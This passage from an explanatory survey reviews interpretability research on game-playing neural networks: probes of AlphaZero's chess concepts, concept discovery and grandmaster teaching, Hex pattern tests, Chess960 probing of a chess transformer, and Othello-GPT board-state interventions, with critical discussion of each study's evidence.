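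| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The average true value is 3, and always guessing 3 would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The score is therefore 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that random guessing also scores 0. On this scale, a probe that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8.

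### What appears, when and where

Stockfish's overall evaluation combines all its other scores, so it is among the most complex concepts in the set. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict it from any layer. Their scores began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on, *r*² was above 0.75 after ten layers. That is high for a sparse weighted sum, but an *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, which means a typical error of about half the concept's standard deviation.

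Many other concepts also became much easier to predict at around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, their scores usually rose over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later layers either select moves or compute things outside the set of concepts they tested. When they probed a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way.

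Part of the rise over the early layers follows from the network's design. Each convolution combines only neighboring squares, so a single layer cannot connect a bishop in one corner with a target in the opposite corner. McGrath and colleagues saw this limit when they broke down each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts beforehand. One pattern in the first layer marked the squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. By the third layer, another pattern showed the opponent's full diagonal moves, and a third showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The researchers interpreted the patterns by looking at sample positions, and they say these interpretations need a quantitative test.

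The concept "the opponent could give checkmate on the next move if it were their turn" became easier to predict throughout the network, not just in the first ten layers. According to the 2021 version of the study, the network therefore looks at least one move ahead instead of leaving this entirely to the search. This is plausible because the policy output learns to imitate the results of a search that has looked ahead. But the probe scores would also fit a network that recognises typical mating patterns without working through any moves, since the current position already determines whether there is a mate threat.

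Some concepts become harder to read out in later layers. One is material imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces, for example by giving a bonus for a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes predicted it best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. Scores for threats and for Stockfish's material evaluation showed a similar pattern. The network may use this information for other computations and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a way that cannot be read out with a weighted sum. In either case, researchers who examined only the last layer would have missed it.

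Several concepts never became predictable, and many of these involve pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same color as that player's only bishop. A low score could also come from the penalty on the probe's weights, which makes some concepts hard to read even when the information is present. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a channel that is active on the square of a queen the player can capture and zero everywhere else. Adding up all 64 activations would give the concept "can capture the queen" exactly, but a sparse probe may keep only the squares where such captures are common and miss captures on the others. This problem may affect pawn concepts more than most, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

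The same penalty affects the comparison with the raw input. One of the researchers' own concepts is the difference in material between the two sides, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The probes could predict this difference only after AlphaZero was trained, and did so better from deeper layers. Yet the difference is an exact weighted sum of the input, so it was already linearly decodable. The sum needs 608 weights, one for each possible combination of side, piece type and square, and the penalty discourages a probe from using so many. Training seems to have concentrated the information so that a probe could read it from a few activations, or from strong ones that need only small weights.

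Being in check is a better example of something the network has to compute. It depends on the combination of an attacking piece, the king and any empty squares between them. As with the lamp and its two switches, no weighted sum of the input can get every case right.

### The positions where the probe was most wrong

If a probe approximates a concept imperfectly, its largest errors may show what it is tracking instead. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation at layer 10 of the fully trained network, looking at the 0.05 percent of test positions with the largest errors (about 15 of 30,000). The probe's prediction was too favorable to White in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

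Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's queen in return. If we count only the pieces on the board, White is nine points behind, but any chess player can see that the exchange is about to even out. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this, because the program's search follows a sequence of captures to its end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the pending capture.

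The probe was trained to predict the value of Stockfish's formula, but the concept it detected in layer 10 seems to be closer to which side is better once the queen is captured. The two concepts agree in most positions, so a probe for one can score well by detecting the other. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, not one chosen for being striking, and they did not adjust the cut-off. Still, they expect that in many other cases a large error will mean only that the probe failed.

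### Predicting the network's evaluation from human concepts

The probes show what information is in the layers but not how it relates to the network's outputs. For this, the researchers reversed the direction of prediction. They took human concepts as the input and fitted a simple formula to AlphaZero's value output:

predicted value = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*).

The function tanh compresses any number to between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences between the two players in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight is 0.1 for a pawn and 0.5 for a rook, a rook is worth five pawns. A player who is a rook ahead but two pawns behind has a predicted value of tanh(0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.29.

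After 128,000 training steps, the fitted piece values were close to the ones that chess books teach. This is a good sign that the network evaluates positions sensibly, but weak evidence about how it does so. The conventional values are estimates of how much each piece helps to win. Fitting this formula to the predictions of any system that predicts results well should therefore give roughly the same weights, whatever the system computes internally.

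The order in which other concepts begin to matter is more informative. A second version of the formula used six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. In McGrath and colleagues' 2022 analysis of three training runs, material and space (the number of safe squares a side has near the center) already had weights reliably different from zero after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility reached that point only after 8,000 steps. Their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards, when the probes also became much better at reading many concepts from the layers. Imbalance never contributed much, which fits the finding that probes could not read it from the last layer.

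Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, reached a similar view by reviewing games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the version from 32,000 steps, which won all 100 of their games, had a solid one. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. The version from 128,000 steps was much better at telling which attacks would succeed, so it could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

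Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or force mate in a few moves, before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers started games from ten tactical and ten positional openings. The version from 64,000 training steps outplayed the one from 32,000 by an estimated 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. The version from 128,000 steps outplayed the one from 64,000 by an estimated 152 and 123 points, respectively. The slightly larger gains in tactical openings fit Kramnik's impression, but the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

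### Openings in AlphaZero and in human history

If chess itself led every learner along the same path, AlphaZero's training might resemble the history of human play. McGrath and colleagues tested this idea on White's first move. They measured how varied the choices were by their entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*. If all 20 possible first moves are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If one move is certain, it is zero.

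The entropy of AlphaZero's first move began at 4.32 bits, as it would for any network that treats all 20 legal moves alike. After a million training steps, it had fallen to an average of 2.86 bits over three runs, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits (just over one equally likely move) before 1800, when nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits (nearly four) in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century.

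The human and AlphaZero records are not fully comparable. The human record mostly shows fairly expert players who learned from one another, and it contains only 135 games from before 1800. AlphaZero's record includes its period as a complete beginner, and its training adds random variation to the opening moves, so weaker moves keep some probability. The contrast may therefore reflect differences between the records as much as a difference in how people and networks learn.

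AlphaZero's opening choices also changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 steps, its move probabilities stayed nearly uniform. Then, within about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of its training, it adopted the king's pawn opening. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of the four most common human replies to that opening had risen from 20 to 80 percent. The network had learned most of what it would learn about the value of pieces shortly before these changes, so the researchers suggest that this knowledge makes good openings recognisable, though they did not test whether one caused the other.

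Separate training runs did not always settle on the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White's bishop attacks a knight that protects a black pawn. Black can answer by bringing out the other knight, which is called the Berlin defense, or by challenging the bishop with a pawn. These are the probabilities that four fully trained networks gave to the two replies:

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
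|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin defense | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn move | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Many experts now consider the two replies equally good, although for a long time they thought the Berlin defense slightly worse. If the replies are about equal, a tiny difference in how two networks evaluate the resulting positions could lead them to choose different moves. The split therefore shows that networks with the same design and the same kind of training can play very differently in the same position, but not that they have different concepts.

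### What the probes cannot settle

Every probe result in the chess study is a correlation, so a probe may be detecting a confounder. For example, one first-layer activation near the center of the board responded to a particular arrangement of a pawn, a bishop and a knight. First-layer activations can depend only on nearby squares, but this one also correlated with rooks in the corners, because the arrangement mostly occurs in openings, before the rooks have moved. A probe for "the rooks are still in the corners" could use this activation even though the rooks have no effect on it.

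Training the probes on human games keeps the set of positions the same while AlphaZero's own play changes during training. The disadvantage is that the probes learn which features occur together in human games, and AlphaZero plays differently.

Stockfish's definitions also make the probe results harder to interpret. Its threats score depends on which threats exist and how much weight Stockfish gives each one. The probes predicted this score poorly, which could mean that the network was not computing threats or that it weighted them differently. Probes for specific threats, such as capturing the queen, did well, which counts against the first explanation. But the researchers found no threshold of probe performance above which they could say that a concept is definitely present.

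They also explain why they did not intervene on the concepts. If a queen shields her own king from an enemy rook that could capture her, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing "the queen can be captured" in this way therefore also changes another concept that matters just as much.

### Testing use as well as presence in Hex

Researchers can get evidence about whether a network uses a concept, without altering any activations, by setting up positions in which a player needs the concept to win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combines this approach with probes of a network that learned the board game Hex by AlphaZero's method. In Hex, the players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, here 9 × 9, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move, and a game cannot end in a draw.

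Hex players learn standard patterns. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces do not touch but share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Players also learn to recognize and ignore "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes on every layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambling is reversible, so it removes no information, but it destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. A concept's selectivity is the probes' accuracy on real boards minus their accuracy on scrambled ones. Selectivity was high for many patterns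 and lower for dead cells. It was low for two patterns along the edges for a different reason: the probes did well even on the scrambled boards.

To test whether the agent used each concept, the researchers built 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two shared cells, and the agent wins if it fills the other and loses if it does not. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, wasting moves on them in 25 percent of the tests. The agent may still recognise dead cells. Training rewards only winning, so an agent that has already secured the win loses nothing by filling one. The concept helps people play neatly but may be of little use to the agent.

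The agent began to improve on these tests before the probes began to find the concepts in its layers. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers a concept and that the network absorbs it later, as it learns to imitate the search. The second part is plausible, but "discovers a concept" may be too strong. In the bridge test, filling the remaining cell wins at once, so a search that looks one move ahead will find that move without any general idea of a bridge. The policy output is better evidence of a learned concept, because it involves no search and also came to choose the right moves, though later than the search did.

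The Hex network also learned which cells on its board touch. A convolutional network has this information built in, but the Hex network receives the cells as a plain list. The researchers compared the weights that its first layer assigns to each cell and found that neighboring cells came to have similar weights. About three quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were almost exactly the true neighbors. This geometry began to appear at about the same time as the other concepts, although one might expect it to come first.

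Probes read a bridge best in the final layers when completing it would win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it was useful only for later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in the chess study, where the best layers for reading check were higher than those for material imbalance. They suggest that immediate wins may take more layers to compute because they depend on the whole board, or that they are close to the output because they directly determine the next move.

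Passing the behavioral tests does not prove that the agent used the intended concepts. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could also pass every test of a connecting pattern by following the rule "interrupt the chain with which the opponent is about to win". They argue that the particular pattern must matter too, because success rates differed somewhat between patterns, but this may be just because some patterns make the right move harder to find. They also did not check whether the agent failed on the same boards where the probes missed the concept, which would have linked the probe results to the agent's behavior.

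## Chess networks where human concepts fit badly or are missing

The probes that McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero could find only concepts specified beforehand, not ideas that players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes both new concepts and new ways of reasoning with concepts people already have. Their results are better evidence for new ways of reasoning than for new concepts.

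### Finding a concept without a label

AlphaZero's search chooses some lines of play over others, and Schut and colleagues assume that a concept often explains the choice. To find advanced concepts, they looked at positions that even a strong version of AlphaZero gets wrong. According to a later account in Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), AlphaZero played 1,308 games from varied openings. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

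For each position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and several inferior ones. The researchers recorded one layer's activations along each line and looked for a direction *v*, which they call a concept vector, that separates the lines:

minimize |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ for those in an inferior line, and *v* · *z* for the weighted sum. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero, as in the chess probes. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it. As written, the formula is trivially satisfied by *v* = 0, so a working version needs the preferred line to lead by some margin, such as 1.

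Suppose a layer has three activations. Their values in the preferred line minus their values in the inferior line are 2, 1 and 0 at the first step, and 2, −1 and 1 at the second. The smallest weights that give the preferred line a lead of 1 at both steps are ½, 0 and 0. The second activation doesn't help because it is higher in the preferred line at the first step but lower at the second.

The purpose of a plan can also be to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for such concepts the inequality is reversed. Inferior lines that branch off at later moves add further conditions. Because each position still gives far fewer conditions than the layer has activations, some vector will almost always satisfy them, so finding one is not evidence of a concept.

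Schut and colleagues therefore tested the method on known concepts. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its two outputs, the condition held on new positions 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92 percent for themes from the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of chess puzzles sorted by theme), and 76 percent for Stockfish's scores. A random vector would satisfy it about 50 percent of the time. When the researchers pushed the network's activations along the vector for a puzzle theme, the policy output solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses these known concepts, but the test did not cover the new ones.

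### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors fit only the position they came from. To remove these, the researchers tested whether a weaker network could learn from each vector. They searched AlphaZero's games for other positions where the preferred line satisfies the same condition, and called these the concept's prototypes. For the weaker network, they used the most recent version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes to imitate the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest.

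This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. In the examples the paper shows, students trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept's test positions than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes also improved on random positions, though by less, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The ranks of the raw inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so more varied boards in AlphaZero's games don't explain the difference.

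For each concept vector, they then measured how well the main directions from each set of games could rebuild it. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. In a simplified example, the vector is (3, 1, 2), human games supply the first two directions, and AlphaZero's games supply the first and third. The human directions miss the 2, for a squared error of 4, and AlphaZero's miss the 1, for a squared error of 1. The novelty score is 3, so the vector passes, even though the human directions account for 10 of its 14 units of squared length. The real filter repeats the comparison with different numbers of directions and keeps a vector only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error every time. It removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

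As the example shows, a vector can pass the filter while lying mostly within the span of human games. The filter also compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, both processed by AlphaZero's network, rather than what the two kinds of player know. A master may understand an idea that seldom comes up in master games. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison further. Schut grants that any judgement of novelty is partly subjective, since a complex new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

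### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first chose a move in every puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

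Schut and colleagues report the scores anonymously and as percentages. The counts below follow from the number of puzzles.

| Player | Before study | After study | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Every player improved, but the fourth by a single puzzle.

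The thesis also reports that scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. It gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error is at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11 percent of the time.

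The main weakness, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that the players took no test on concepts they had not studied. They may just have learned to look for the kind of move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut acknowledges this possibility but doubts that the effect was large, because top players already work with chess engines all the time. However, the student networks also improved on positions unrelated to the concept, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. A control group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, like the control for the networks, would have helped settle the question.

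The scoring could also err in the other direction, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose a different one, which counted as a failure. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, calls the human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from a dozen worked examples, but weak evidence that they learned the concept in the vector.

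### What the new concepts look like

One player solved none of a concept's four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it off, then retreated it to the same square. This tempts Black into advancing the pawn, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stands better, but only because that pawn has moved.

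Schut and colleagues point out that players already know how to provoke a pawn in this way, but they consider it potentially new to do so in preparation for a queen sacrifice that brings a slow, strategic advantage. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in which concepts it treats as relevant. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, a chess player might find AlphaZero's concepts quite familiar but the situations in which each one matters unfamiliar.

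According to the thesis, it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. To get some idea, the researchers tested statistically which human concepts tend to occur with each new one, and linked the pairs that passed. The concept with the bishop detour has strong links to space and to recapturing material. But the full network contains 180,609 of the 625,681 possible links, or 29 percent, so almost any vector would have links to some human concepts. So far, only the vector itself specifies this concept exactly.

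### Feature dictionaries and written motifs

Schut and colleagues fit a separate vector for every position. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one large set of features for all positions. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the two approaches in a study of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The autoencoder receives activations from the starting position together with those from a later position, which lies on either a good or a bad line. Its features fall into a common group *c* and a contrasting group *d*, and training adds a penalty,

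|*c*⁺ − *c*⁻| + |*d*⁺ × *d*⁻|,

where plus and minus mark the good and the bad line, and the bars add up the sizes over all features in the group. The first term pushes the common features to be equal on both lines. The second is zero only if no contrasting feature is active on both, so these features should capture whatever distinguishes a good plan from a bad one.

The contrasting features hardly separated good lines from bad ones. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell them apart and scored it by F1, which combines the share of lines labelled good that really are good with the share of good lines found. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line are equally common. The probe scored 0.566 with the contrasting features and 0.537 with the common ones, which ideally would carry no information about whether a line is good. The two features Poupart illustrates seem to match the protection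 of pieces and threats by a rook. Both are familiar ideas, and Poupart acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked.

Work from 2026 has put more effort into checking feature labels. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) interprets features by the squares that activate them most, then writes a chess rule for a feature and measures how often the rule and the feature agree. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. It also reports features for lesser-known patterns.

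Researchers can also test how far human concepts apply by checking whether any describable idea predicts a chess engine's preferences, without looking inside the network. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models write motifs as short programs that return true or false for a position. A good motif is true in positions that follow Stockfish's best move and false in positions that follow a weaker one. It must also be false in "nearby negatives", where play begins with the best move but a later mistake loses the advantage. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on these three kinds of position, each measured on eight new positions.

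When simply asked for an explanation, the eight language models averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. Many of their motifs were incidental features of the position, such as a queen standing on a particular square. A method that first collects motifs more common in winning than in losing positions raised the averages to between 0.17 and 0.30. These are low scores on a severe scale. A motif that stays the same throughout a set of closely related positions scores zero, while a coin toss for every position would average about 0.35 because its errors are spread over all three groups.

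Some of the motifs are precise but are not ordinary human concepts. One counts material only on the central squares from c3 to f6. It holds more often in winning positions than in losing ones, yet no chess teacher would use it. Human judgement is also not a very consistent standard. When two titled players compared the same pair of explanations, they preferred the same one only 63 percent of the time. Press and Golubev note that their score measures how well an idea generalizes, not whether it matches the engine's internal computation.

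### Human concepts that fade with depth

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a mismatch of the opposite kind, in which a network seems to lose human concepts as its computation proceeds. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with 270 million weights and 18 layers. It reads the board and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 symbols, called tokens, and plays at grandmaster level without any search. Ruoss and colleagues built it and trained it on positions from recorded games that Stockfish had evaluated, whereas AlphaZero learned by self-play. Any human concepts in the network may therefore come partly from the games and from Stockfish.

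The study covers six strategic concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, including control of the center and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. Experts labeled these positions. Memorized openings are useless in Chess960, but the strategic concepts still apply.

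The researchers trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15: concept vectors adapted from Schut and colleagues, a linear probe (logistic regression), and a small neural network. In the early layers, the concept vectors reached 80 to 85 percent accuracy for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy for most concepts was between 50 percent (chance) and 65 percent.

According to the abstract, recognition also drops by 10 to 20 percent when the probes move from standard chess to Chess960. The paper's own table of results shows smaller drops. These are the differences in percentage points for probes that trained on standard positions:

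| Concept | Concept vector | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Kingside pawn advances | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Center control | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Knight outposts | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Pawn play in the center | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The drops average 7.6 points, and only four of the 18 reach 10. As a share of the original accuracy, they range from 2 to 15 percent. Each figure is uncertain by several points because there are so few Chess960 positions, but accuracy fell in all 18 cases, so the decline is probably real.

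Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorized patterns than on an abstract understanding of the concepts. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, closer to amateur level, which supports their conclusion. But the probes may be at fault. A probe trained on standard chess can rely on a confounder, such as the usual arrangement of pieces around a castled king, and fail when that arrangement is missing, even if the network still encodes the concept.

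New probes trained on Chess960 positions could distinguish between these explanations. If the old probes were the only problem, the new ones should do about as well as probes do on standard chess, but they did not. The new linear probe did even worse on all six concepts than the one carried over from standard chess, although the new neural probe did better than its carried-over counterpart on all six. However, the new probes had at most 40 training examples of each concept, which could explain poor scores without any weakness in the network. A fairer comparison would train the probes on equal numbers of standard and Chess960 positions and test them on each kind separately.

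The decline across layers is larger, and Lomasov and colleagues describe it as a drift towards "alien representations". But the network may instead discard a concept after using it, as AlphaZero may do with material imbalance. Two of the three probes also read only the activations at the move's token, from which the network produces its output. Late in the computation, these activations may contain little beyond the evaluation of the move, while the concept remains readable at other tokens. The neural probe reads all 79 tokens and its accuracy also declines, but that accuracy is too low even on standard chess (57 to 67 percent) to rule out this possibility.

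Researchers could test whether the network uses a concept and then drops it by removing the concept's direction in an early layer and checking whether the network chooses different moves. Lomasov and colleagues did not do this. They also report no scores for the raw input or for an untrained network, so the high accuracy in early layers may partly reflect how easy it is to read a pawn advance off the board, rather than a similarity to human thinking.

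Concepts do not always fade in the later layers of chess networks. In AlphaZero, most readable concepts remained readable there. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites the example of the bishop pair, which McGrath and colleagues could read most clearly in the middle to late layers.

Lomasov and colleagues argue that systems become more alien as they become more capable. But they compared layers of one network, which all contribute to the same moves, so their comparison doesn't show what changes as a network becomes more capable. Testing the claim requires comparing weaker networks with stronger ones, as the saved versions of AlphaZero allow. In those versions, many human concepts became easier to read as the network grew stronger.

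## Testing whether a network uses a concept: models of Othello and chess

Most of the chess evidence so far comes from probes, which cannot show that a network uses the information they detect. To test for use, researchers can change the activations that encode a fact, such as the color of a disc on a certain square. They then check whether the network's output matches what it should be if the altered fact were true.

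This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes, since damage to almost any part of a network changes something. When Bau and colleagues ablated tree units in an image generator, nobody could say exactly what the picture should look like without those units. In a board game, the rules determine which moves are legal on any board, including one that exists only in a network's activations.

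### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs change color. Anyone who has only a list of the moves must track these changes to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists, only to predict the next move. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in its design indicates which squares are neighbors. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 tournament games.

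In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the second version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained the network again without any game that opens at C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes were small networks with one middle layer. These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

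| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe might itself compute the colors from traces of the move list. But an untrained network also preserves such traces, and a nonlinear probe of that network did hardly better than a linear one. So training must have made the board much easier to extract.

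To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time in the encoded board. Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns the disc on D5 from white to black. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the middle of the board now looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | | black | |
| D | | black | black | |
| E | | white | black | |

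White can play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white instead of black, C6 would become illegal, because a disc there would no longer trap any black discs, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. No real game can reach this altered board, since Black's first move always turns a white disc black. If the network computes legal moves from its encoded board, changing D5 in that encoding should still produce the new list of legal moves.

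The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered square. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top *N* predictions and the legal moves missing from them. These errors averaged 0.12 per board on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 0.06 on 1,000 that it cannot. Without the edits, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of the edits produced exactly the right list.

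The adjustment was designed only to change the probe's answer and used no information about which moves would become legal, so the match is strong evidence that the later layers use the encoded board to compute legal moves.

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

Because the linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the choice of concept was the problem. They labeled each disc by whether it belongs to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs").

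Suppose White answers C5 with C4. The labels of two squares then develop as follows:

| Position | Player to move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white, theirs | black, mine |
| After C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| After C4 | Black | black, mine | black, mine |

E5 stays black throughout, but its label changes every turn. D5 changes color on the first move and keeps its label.

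A disc is white when exactly one of two statements is true: "the disc is theirs" and "White is to move". This relationship is an exclusive or (XOR), so a linear probe could not read the color from a layer that represents each statement as one direction, but a small nonlinear probe could.

With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent. A probe that recognized empty squares and guessed the colors of the rest would score close to the lower figure. Averaged over a game, about 53 percent of squares are empty, so it would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent of the time. The paper's control, which probed an untrained network, is less helpful. Those probes scored at most 37 percent, which is worse than always guessing "empty", so something other than missing information must have held them back.

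The edits also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. The network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, provide further support. Some heads drew only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, a pattern the researchers could see without a probe.

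A failed probe may therefore mean that researchers tried the wrong human concept. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. "Mine" is as human a concept as "black", and arguably more useful in a game with the same rules for both sides, but researchers didn't think of it first. A similar explanation may apply to some of the pawn concepts that probes could not find in AlphaZero, although AlphaZero's input already describes each piece by whether it belongs to the player to move.

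Later studies found encodings of the board in other networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found a linear encoding even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

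### Deleting a piece from a chess language model

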